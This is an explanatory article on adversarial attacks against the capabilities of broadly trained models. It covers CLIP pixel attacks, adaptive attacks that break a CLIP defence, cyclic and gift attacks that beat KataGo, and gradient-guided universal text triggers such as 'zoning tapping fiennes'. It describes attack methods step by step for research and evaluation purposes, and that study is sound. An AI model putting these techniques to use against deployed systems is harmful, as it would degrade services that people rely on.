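# Adversarial attacks on what broadly trained AI models can do

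## What counts as an adversarial attack on a model's capabilities?

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model err, while the correct answer stays the same and a person would still see it. For example, a photograph of a red fox with faint shapes laid over it is adversarial if someone added the shapes to get a wrong answer and people can still see the fox. Researchers had demonstrated such inputs against the simple classifiers in spam filters by 2004, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). In 2013 two groups independently found a general method for building them against neural networks.

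Large language models, and image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn from much broader data than any single task needs. The breadth hypothesis is the claim that broader training data makes a model harder to break with adversarial inputs. Programs that learned the board game Go only from their own games made this somewhat more plausible, because they had blind spots that human players could exploit.

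A capability attack is an adversarial input that makes a model fail at a task with a checkable right answer, such as sorting film reviews or solving a mathematics problem. A jailbreak, by contrast, makes a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. NIST classifies capability attacks under "evasion", while *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that take in pictures or sound as well as text, calls them "integrity attacks". Of the 65 studies the survey tabulates, 20 targeted correctness and 21 targeted safety rules.

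### Hard inputs, random noise and attacks

An adversarial input differs from a merely hard one in how it was chosen. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", counts his own phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. He had looked for a setting that would confuse a leading vision model, and the model tagged the photograph only as "material". If the same photograph had appeared in an ordinary test set, it would have been just a hard input. It is still a borderline case, because his family could tell that it showed fruit but were not sure it was an apple. Goodfellow does not require an attack to succeed; if he did, the error rate on adversarial inputs would be 100% by definition.

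Wording can trip a model up without any attacker. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran language models on standard test questions and then on the same questions with typos, stray spaces or paraphrases. Nobody tuned these changes to a model's weak points. To tell hard questions from sensitivity to wording, they split the variance in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

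Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V_item is the spread between questions, and V_prompt is the spread between versions of the same question. If a model always gets question A right and question B wrong, all the variance is in V_item, and B is hard for the model however it is worded. If it gets each question right in half of the versions, all the variance is in V_prompt. Wording accounted for up to half of the variance in the results, which is an upper limit because each version was run only once and some answers vary by chance. The most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by about 6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9 for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning), averaged over six multiple-choice tests. An attack has to lower accuracy by more than this to be evidence of anything beyond the effect of sloppy typing.

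Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) searched for a small change to each photograph that would flip the answer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They found one for 94.2% of the photographs. They then tried 2,000 samples of random noise on each of those photographs, at up to ten times the size of the change that had worked, and the answer flipped for only 2.5% of them.

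The reason is geometric. A photograph at the resolution they used is a list of 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Suppose the border between two answers is flat and lies at distance ε from the point. An attacker can reach it with a step of length ε straight toward it. A random step of length δ goes mostly sideways and typically moves only about δ/√n toward the border, where n is the number of dimensions, or about δ/388 here. Noise ten times as long as the attacker's step therefore covers about a fortieth of the distance. Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of random noise crossing a flat border shrinks exponentially as n grows. Real borders bend, which may be why noise still changed the model's answer for a few photographs.

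This is why researchers distinguish average-case from worst-case accuracy. Average-case accuracy is the share of inputs a model gets right when no attacker has changed them, while worst-case accuracy is the share it gets right under every change the attacker is free to make. Suppose a model gets every picture in a set right until it is attacked, and three attacks each break a different fifth of the set. Accuracy is 80% under each attack, and therefore on average, but an attacker who picks the best of the three for each picture reduces it to 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences that turned out not to work, recommends scoring a model against the best attack on each picture. Averages can also hide large differences in everyday use. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small language models on different phrasings and layouts of one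 sentiment task, and found a gap between best and worst accuracy of 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Broad pretraining means training a model on very large and varied data before training it for any particular task. A language model learns to predict the next word in text from across the web. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts (Su and Balogh, 2025, *ATAC*). It has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists more similar when the image and text match.

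Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Sometimes developers leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a final layer on top. Chatbots also go through post-training, in which they learn to follow instructions. These later stages complicate the breadth hypothesis, because when an attack breaks a fine-tuned model, the weakness may come from the narrow second stage rather than the broad first one.

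Zero-shot classification means sorting inputs into classes described in words, without training on labelled examples of the task. To sort animal photographs with CLIP, a user writes phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then runs the phrases and each photograph through CLIP's two networks, which turn them into lists of numbers. CLIP picks the phrase whose list points in the direction closest to the photograph's. This is the cleanest setting for testing the breadth hypothesis on CLIP, because the model has had no further training on a narrow task that could explain its errors.

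### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to compute gradients. These show how a tiny change to each part of the input would affect the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The usual method for pictures is projected gradient descent. In the version that Su and Balogh ran against CLIP, the attacker starts from the picture plus a little random noise and computes the gradient of the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel value by 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value more than 4/255 from the original back to that limit, and repeats the whole step ten times. This doesn't work directly on text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attackers search through possible swaps and additions instead.

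In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's weights. Some services return a probability for each possible answer, so the attacker can tell that a change is helping before the answer flips. Others return only the answer, so the attacker has to search along the boundary between answers by trial and error. This is slower but often practical. According to NIST, recent methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for different amounts of access, so readers can't tell from the label alone how hard an attack was.

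Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's aim. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong answer.

### What the attacker may change

A capability attack shows an error only if it leaves the right answer unchanged, a condition researchers call label preservation. Most attacks start from an ordinary input with a known answer, and the attacker assumes that the altered input has the same answer. *SoK* (2024), a paper of formal definitions, calls the original input a "grounded" example.

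With text, the assumption often fails because changing a word can change the correct label. Take the review "A gripping story with a moving end". If an attacker misspells "gripping" and a classifier switches from positive to negative, the classifier has erred. If the attacker instead replaces "moving" with "tiresome", the review becomes mixed at best, and the switch may be right. To check for such changes, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) has people label the altered texts and compares their accuracy with their accuracy on the originals. Software is a poor substitute for human judgment here, as shown by *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry to a competition in attacking text classifiers. Automatic scores suggested that the altered texts had mostly kept their meaning, but human checkers found that only 11% had. The software compared texts sentence by sentence and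 averaged the results, so reversing the meaning of one sentence could have little effect on the score if the others were unchanged.

Romanou and colleagues use a more practical test. A change must preserve the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it. Their typos and paraphrases kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases checked. A language model did most of the checking, and three experts labelled a sample of the riskiest changes.

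For pictures, the usual safeguard is a limit on the size of the changes. A digital picture stores brightness as values from 0 to 255, and a limit of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most four steps. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes, ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one, and ε is the limit. Goodfellow sees the limit as a way to guarantee that the altered picture still belongs to its original class without paying someone to label it again, and he thinks it should be as loose as that guarantee allows. Many people instead think the limit is meant to keep the changes invisible.

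He illustrates the point with handwritten digits whose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. One 4 and one 9 are only 2.83 apart in straight-line distance, while a 4 with random speckle added is 4.8 from the original and still plainly a 4. So a straight-line limit loose enough to allow the speckle would also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9. The largest change to any single pixel is a better measure here. It is 0.3 for the speckle and at least 0.76 between any two different digits (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s).

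A visible change also counts as an adversarial attack if a person can still answer correctly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many real attackers don't need their changes to be invisible. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, and viewers will put up with it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put visible geometric masks over photographs and tested six people on them. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every mask strength. Most attacks on text and mathematics also make visible changes, by adding or swapping a few words.

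### Reuse and adaptation

Some attacks work on only one input, so the attacker must start again for the next. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that causes errors when added to many different images. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual limit on the size of these changes as 10/255. The counterpart in text is a universal trigger, a fixed piece of text that causes errors across many inputs. It is called a universal suffix if it goes at the end. Universal attacks are easier to repeat, and they are also more informative, because a pattern that works on most inputs points to a general weakness in the model rather than isolated failures.

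An attack transfers when it works on a model, dataset or task other than the one the attacker built it on. Attackers who don't have a model's weights can therefore build an attack on their own model and use it against the target. Goodfellow describes an experiment in which researchers made pictures to fool four image classifiers at once and then tested them on a fifth. Whichever classifier they held out got at most 6% of the pictures right.

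A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better attack may exist. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker improves using the target's responses or its known defences. Goodfellow notes that the defender usually wins if the attacker has to commit first, because the defender can train on the attacks. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence, which makes the defender's problem extremely hard. Su and Balogh tested this on their own defence for CLIP, which flips and rotates each picture, measures how CLIP's list of numbers for it shifts, and corrects for the shift. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, CLIP with the defence kept 76.67% accuracy on average over six datasets. Under an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence, and with the same 4/255 limit, it kept 7.21%.

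### How to read the results

Attack success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong after the attack. Both Zimmerli and colleagues and *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through sound, define it this way to exclude mistakes the model would have made anyway.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Under attack, it gets 20 of those 80 wrong, but 10 of its earlier mistakes become correct. The attack success rate is 20/80, or 25%, while accuracy falls 10 points, from 80% to 70%. Calculating the success rate from the two accuracies alone gives 10/80, or 12.5%, which is too low. Across 36 vision models and 19 attacks, Zimmerli and colleagues found that this shortcut underestimated the success rate by about 3 points on average. Papers on universal perturbations mostly report a "fooling ratio" instead, which Zhang and colleagues define as the share of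 inputs whose answer changes. Here it would be at least 30%, because the 10 corrected answers also count as successes.

Relative figures cause more confusion still. In this invented example, no mistakes come right by luck:

| | Errors before | Errors after | Relative rise in errors | Loss of accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 6% | 200% | 4 points | 4% |
| Model B | 40% | 80% | 100% | 40 points | 67% |

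A small loss of accuracy looks more dramatic as a relative increase in errors when the model was more accurate to begin with. The attack tripled model A's errors, but model A still answers 94 of 100 questions correctly. Model B, whose errors rose half as much in relative terms, is now nearly useless.

Success rates from different papers often can't be compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for jailbreaks, where the meaning of "attack success rate" varies between papers and even within them, and much of its argument also applies to capability attacks. One difference is the number of tries allowed. An attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in twenty independent tries 88% of the time. Capability attacks are harder to measure because models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. A model that gets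 a question wrong on 2% of tries will get it wrong at least once in twenty about a third of the time, so the success rate of an attacker with twenty tries should be compared with how often the same model fails at least once in twenty tries at the original question.

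## Why might broad training make a model robust, and why might it not?

The hypothesis that broad training makes a model robust draws much of its appeal from Go programs that learned only from their own games. The best of them play far better than any human, yet they lose to a strategy that human amateurs can beat. If narrow training caused the weakness, a model trained on much of the web might not share it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that the AI safety community has often assumed, more generally, that robustness would come naturally.

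### How researchers beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both to explore likely continuations and then picks a move. The number of "visits" per move measures how much searching the program does.

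KataGo learns by playing itself. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of winning closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from. This gave some reason to expect KataGo to be robust. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and KataGo should encounter any easily found weakness during training, because the copy it plays against would exploit it.

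Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training a program solely to beat KataGo. They used KataGo's training method with two main changes. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it first played early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its weights, which they call "gray-box" access. During games, the attacking program could only place stones or pass.

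The first successful attack was close to a technicality, in which KataGo passed too early and ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the formal rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacking program lost all 1,000 test games. After they trained it again against the patched KataGo, it found a more serious weakness.

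In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attack begins with a small group of the attacker's stones, which KataGo surrounds. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones, which now form a ring with enemy stones both inside and outside it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker wins by capturing it. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 99% for most of a typical game, and it often collapses only one move before the capture.

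The attacking program won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is already much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but no practical amount would have made it safe. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

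The attacking program is so bad at Go that human amateurs beat it, although KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of a real attack, because a program that was better than KataGo would beat amateurs too.

People can also copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the program's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. For comparison, when the leading professional Shin Jin-seo became the first player to win an official game against KataGo, in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

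Human players used the cyclic attack to beat several other Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The attacking program did much worse against opponents it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. The weakness was widespread, but exploiting it in a new program took some adjustment that only the human players could make.

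### Three defences and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions containing such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether KataGo had become robust or had only learned to counter that one attack. They tested this defence and two of their own by training new attacking programs against each.

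Tseng and colleagues' first defence was to train KataGo against the latest attacking program, then train the attacking program against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, about 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play. For their other defence, they trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. They estimate that the transformer program plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

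| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
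| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by the same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, adapted to the new network | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one that does not depend on a ring. In it, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. Training this attack took 6% as much computation as training its target.

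The defences still made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against the arms-race version at 4,096 visits, where the original attack had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time. The last attacker in the arms race did much better, but it needed 26% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. But training against one ring attack did not carry over well to others, which differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A human finds all of them about equally easy to handle.

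### Is narrow self-play to blame?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the program might be vulnerable to the cyclic attack because it uses a convolutional network. Such a network could learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and the rule could fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues later built a transformer that also lost to the attack, so convolution can't be the whole explanation, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

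*Adversarial policies in Go* calls self-play "a likely remaining candidate" for the cause of the programs' vulnerability. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails elsewhere. The paper also reports Wu's suggestion that Go programs struggle to judge groups that loop around and connect to themselves, and that such groups are normally very rare. On this account, the training data were narrow because hardly any of the enormous number of games contained these loops.

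The results of the defences count against the simplest form of this explanation, that KataGo only lacked examples of rings, because adding many examples did not fix the problem. The added games may have covered only a few of the enormous number of ring variations. In that case, the network generalises poorly from the rings it has seen, and wider data might or might not change that. Human amateurs need very little practice to understand the danger, perhaps because they have broad experience of shapes and enclosures outside Go, as the breadth hypothesis would suggest, or perhaps because they learn in a way that neural networks do not.

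The more serious gap is that none of these experiments compared self-play with broader training. A fair test would need two Go programs of similar strength and design, one trained on self-play and the other on a much wider range of games and opponents, and would attack both with equal effort. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness could come from "deep learning more generally". The Go results therefore make the breadth hypothesis plausible but provide little evidence for it.

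### Reasons to expect breadth to help

Unaltered pictures provide better evidence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and compared it with ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Both models classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, although CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, ResNet-101's accuracy fell to 25.2%, while CLIP's fell only to 60.2%. On a collection of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions, ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%.

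The gap was widest on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, where ResNet-101 scored 2.7% and CLIP 77.1%. This comparison favors CLIP because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a closely related ResNet got wrong. The scores show that a model trained on broader data can avoid many of another model's mistakes, but not how CLIP would do on photographs chosen because CLIP gets them wrong.

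CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in several ways besides the variety of its data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of data, the variety of the data, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the training objective. In one experiment, they trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet photographs paired with their original Flickr captions. These models learned from language, as CLIP does, but from ImageNet's narrower range of pictures, and they were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that CLIP's more diverse training data were the main cause of its robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

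Varied training data may make a model more robust because shortcuts fail during training. A classifier trained only on photographs of foxes can rely on the texture of their fur. If the training data also include cartoons and woodcuts, texture is less useful and the outline matters more. Narrow training can undo some of this benefit. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier for ImageNet on top of CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other datasets fell slightly.

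The sketches and cartoons still test only average-case accuracy, because their artists were not trying to fool CLIP.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) also gave a theoretical argument, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, that resisting attackers takes more data. They studied a simple problem with two classes, in which each example is a list of d numbers. Each number carries a weak signal about the class, of size about 1, mixed with random noise of size σ. They let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of d. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, the noise would be roughly twenty times as large as the signal.

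A classifier can estimate the signal by averaging the examples it has seen. After a single example, its estimate of each number is mostly noise. But the errors point in random directions and largely cancel out when the classifier adds up thousands of weak clues about a new input, so one example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. An attacker who can move each number by a small amount ε will move it in whichever direction the classifier's estimate makes most harmful, and the errors then add up. Averaging n examples shrinks the error in each estimate to about σ/√n. To withstand the attack, the classifier needs ε times that error to be no larger than the signal:

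εσ/√n ≲ 1, so n ≳ ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d

For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with the square root of d, which is 388 for that picture, while ordinary learning needs one example for any d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can improve on this growth by more than a logarithmic factor for this problem.

The result gives some hope to those who think current models are fragile because they have seen too little data, but it concerns more data of the same kind, not more varied data. It shows that an attack-resistant classifier may need many more examples, but not whether ordinary training on those examples would produce one. In the paper's experiments on real images, the models trained on attacked versions of the images. The amount of extra data needed also depends on the problem. In a second toy problem, where each number could take only two values,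 a simple rounding step removed the need for any.

### Reasons to expect breadth not to help

Training rewards a model for doing well on inputs that are likely in its data, and an attacker is free to look for unlikely ones. Suppose the possible inputs fall into kinds, where kind i makes up a share qᵢ of the data and the model gets a fraction eᵢ of that kind wrong. Its average error is then

E = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + q₃e₃ + …

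If rings of stones appeared in one self-play game in 100,000 (an invented figure) and KataGo lost every one of those games, its overall win rate would fall by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Training would probably do little to fix the problem, even though an attacker can make the ring appear in every game.

Broader training data contain a larger share of some rare kinds of example, which should help with situations like the ring, but they can't cover everything an attacker might do. Under the limit of 4/255 on pixel changes, each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture can take up to nine values, so a single photograph has up to about 10^143,640 permitted versions. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures. It could only be robust to all these versions by generalising, and the same would be true with any plausible increase in data. Models already generalise well to random changes, as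 Sutton and colleagues found for ResNet50, but an attacker can choose the few directions of change in which they don't.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation for why such directions exist. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the class, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

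average of [ the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using it, because it improves accuracy on normal inputs.

To show that models use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took training pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that a classifier would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels made no sense, since a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, and it classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify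 ordinary pictures.

This is a problem for the breadth hypothesis because more data would not make a model drop a pattern that remains predictive. If a faint texture appears with cats across the whole web, training on the web would encourage a model to use it as much as training on CIFAR-10 would. Varied data could still keep a model from relying on patterns peculiar to one collection, such as traces of a particular camera or resizing method. How much breadth helps would then depend on how many fragile features are peculiar to one collection, which the CIFAR-10 experiment can't show. Reliance on fragile features would also explain why attacks transfer so readily between models, because two models that learn the same task from similar data are likely to pick up many of the same ones.

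A further theoretical result suggests that more data could even make things worse if the model doesn't grow. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied models that fit their training data very closely, including the random errors in the labels. They measured a model's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output that it can produce per unit of change in the input. For a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, they proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

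L ≳ √(nd/p)

The proof is a counting argument. A smooth function can't easily fit random noise, and the chance that any given function with sensitivity L fits the noise in n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the bound.

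With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions and a model with a billion parameters, nd/p is 1, and so is the bound. With ten times as many examples and the same model, the bound rises to √10, or about 3.2. If the model also has ten times as many parameters, the bound returns to 1.

Larger models might therefore be enough to solve the problem. KataGo and most of the image classifiers that researchers have attacked are tiny compared with current language models, and on this view, more than a decade of failed defences for small networks would be weak evidence about large ones. Bubeck and Sellke speculatively estimated that a robust ImageNet model might need at least ten billion parameters, far more than such classifiers usually have. For CLIP's 400 million pictures, setting p equal to nd would mean about 60 trillion parameters. That figure is almost certainly too high, because neighbouring pixels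 are so alike that pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

But the bound only sets a minimum for sensitivity. A model with more parameters than nd could be smooth, and nothing in the proof shows that training would make it so. (A later section covers what experiments have found about data and model size.)

The bound also depends on assumptions that broadly trained models may not meet. The labels must contain real noise, and the model must fit the training examples more closely than a perfect predictor could, given that noise. A language model that sees most of its training text only once or a few times usually doesn't memorise it that closely. The inputs must be spread out so that smooth functions are nearly constant across most of them (the "isoperimetry" of the title), which is a reasonable idealisation for pictures but harder to interpret for text. And L measures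 the model's steepest slope anywhere, so a high value doesn't prove that the model is fragile around ordinary inputs. The result is a good reason not to expect more data alone to make a model robust, but it is weak evidence that broad pretraining makes models fragile.

### Three versions of the breadth hypothesis

The claim that broad training makes models robust can mean at least three things, and an attack that refutes one may be irrelevant to another.

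The strong version of the claim is that broad training removes adversarial failures. One reliable capability attack on a broadly trained model is enough to refute it, provided that the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged and makes the model fail much more often than it does on similar inputs that weren't tuned against it. Few researchers would defend this version explicitly, but anyone who expects models to become robust simply because their training data grow has to believe it.

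The comparative claim is that broad training makes adversarial failures rarer, or harder to find, than in comparable narrow models. A successful attack on CLIP does not refute this, because a comparable narrow model might be even easier to attack. Testing the claim requires two models of similar size, design and accuracy on ordinary inputs that differ in the variety of their training data, and an equally thorough adaptive attack on each. If the attacker succeeds as often against the broad model, with input changes of the same size and no more computation or queries, the claim is wrong for that task. Such pairs are hard to find because broadly trained models are usually also larger and more accurate, and nobody trains a narrow language model at the scale of the leading broad ones.

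The limited version of the claim is that broad training removes only blind spots for unfamiliar situations, such as a ring of stones in Go or a sketch shown to a classifier that has seen only photographs. This version is consistent with carefully computed pixel changes continuing to work. Repeated failures by a broadly trained model on a kind of input that a person can describe in a sentence and recreate by hand, as Pelrine did with the ring, would count against it. So would evidence that broad models do no better than narrow ones on situations that were rare in the narrow models' training data.

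The claim that broad training makes a model robust is hard to disprove, because after any failure a supporter can say that the situation must have been missing from the training data and that still broader data would fix it. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide what counts as unfamiliar before they run the attack, for instance by counting how often similar inputs occur in the data. This is harder for text than for pictures, because a string of unrelated words can be both very unfamiliar to the model and tuned by an attacker to make it fail.

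## What did universal triggers reveal about text classifiers?

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used an automatic search to find an early universal trigger for text classifiers, "zoning tapping fiennes". In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, they put these words in front of favourable film reviews, and a classifier labelled most of the reviews negative. Much later work builds on this search method, including work on suffixes used to attack general-purpose language models.

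### How the search works

The attacker picks a wrong label to aim for, such as "negative" for positive reviews, and puts a placeholder trigger such as "the the the" in front of every review in a batch. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The attacker computes the loss for the wrong label, which is low when the model gives that label a high probability. The attacker then computes the gradient of this loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding, averaged over the batch.

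The gradient gives a rough guide to which whole word to try next. Let e(w) be the embedding of the current word, e(v) the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient. Swapping w for v should then change the loss by about

(e(v) − e(w)) · g

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight slope. Ranking the whole vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the model once. The attacker then tries the best-ranked words (20 of them in the sentiment attacks) in the actual model, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and moves on to the next word of the trigger. After the last word, the attacker starts again with a new batch, and continues until the trigger stops changing. The ranking step comes from HotFlip, an earlier method for changing words in one text at a time.

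Here is one replacement with invented numbers. The current word is "the", with embedding (1, 1), and the gradient is (2, −1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| "quiet" | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| "tapping" | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | −2 − 1 = −3 |

The attacker drops "film", which would make the wrong label less likely. If the current loss is 4.0, the estimated losses are 3.0 for "quiet" and 1.0 for "tapping". These estimates assume the loss changes along a straight line, which it doesn't, so the attacker runs the model with each word to find the true losses. Suppose they are 2.9 for "quiet" and 2.6 for "tapping". "Tapping" still gives the lower loss, but by 0.3 rather than the estimated 2.0. Since the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the wrong label, swapping in "tapping"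 raises p from about 2% to about 7%.

### Results by task

Wallace and colleagues attacked sentiment classifiers that judge sentences from film reviews. They excluded a long list of sentiment words from the search, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would not be a fair attack. One classifier used word2vec, a ready-made set of word embeddings. Another used ELMo, a language model that computes a new embedding for each word from its context. ELMo has no fixed list of word embeddings to choose from, so they attacked that classifier by searching for four characters instead of whole words.

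| Classifier | Added text | Reviews attacked | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | "zoning tapping fiennes" | Positive | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| word2vec | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | Negative | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| ELMo | "u^{b" | Positive | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| ELMo | "m&s~" | Negative | 90.1% | 52.2% |

The attack had its largest effect on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing inference. Given a premise, such as "A dog runs in a field", and a hypothesis, such as "An animal is outside", the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The attack added a single word to the front of the hypothesis. Adding "championship" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%, averaged over three models, and "nobody" lowered it even further. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less, by an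 average of 8 to 19 percentage points depending on the model.

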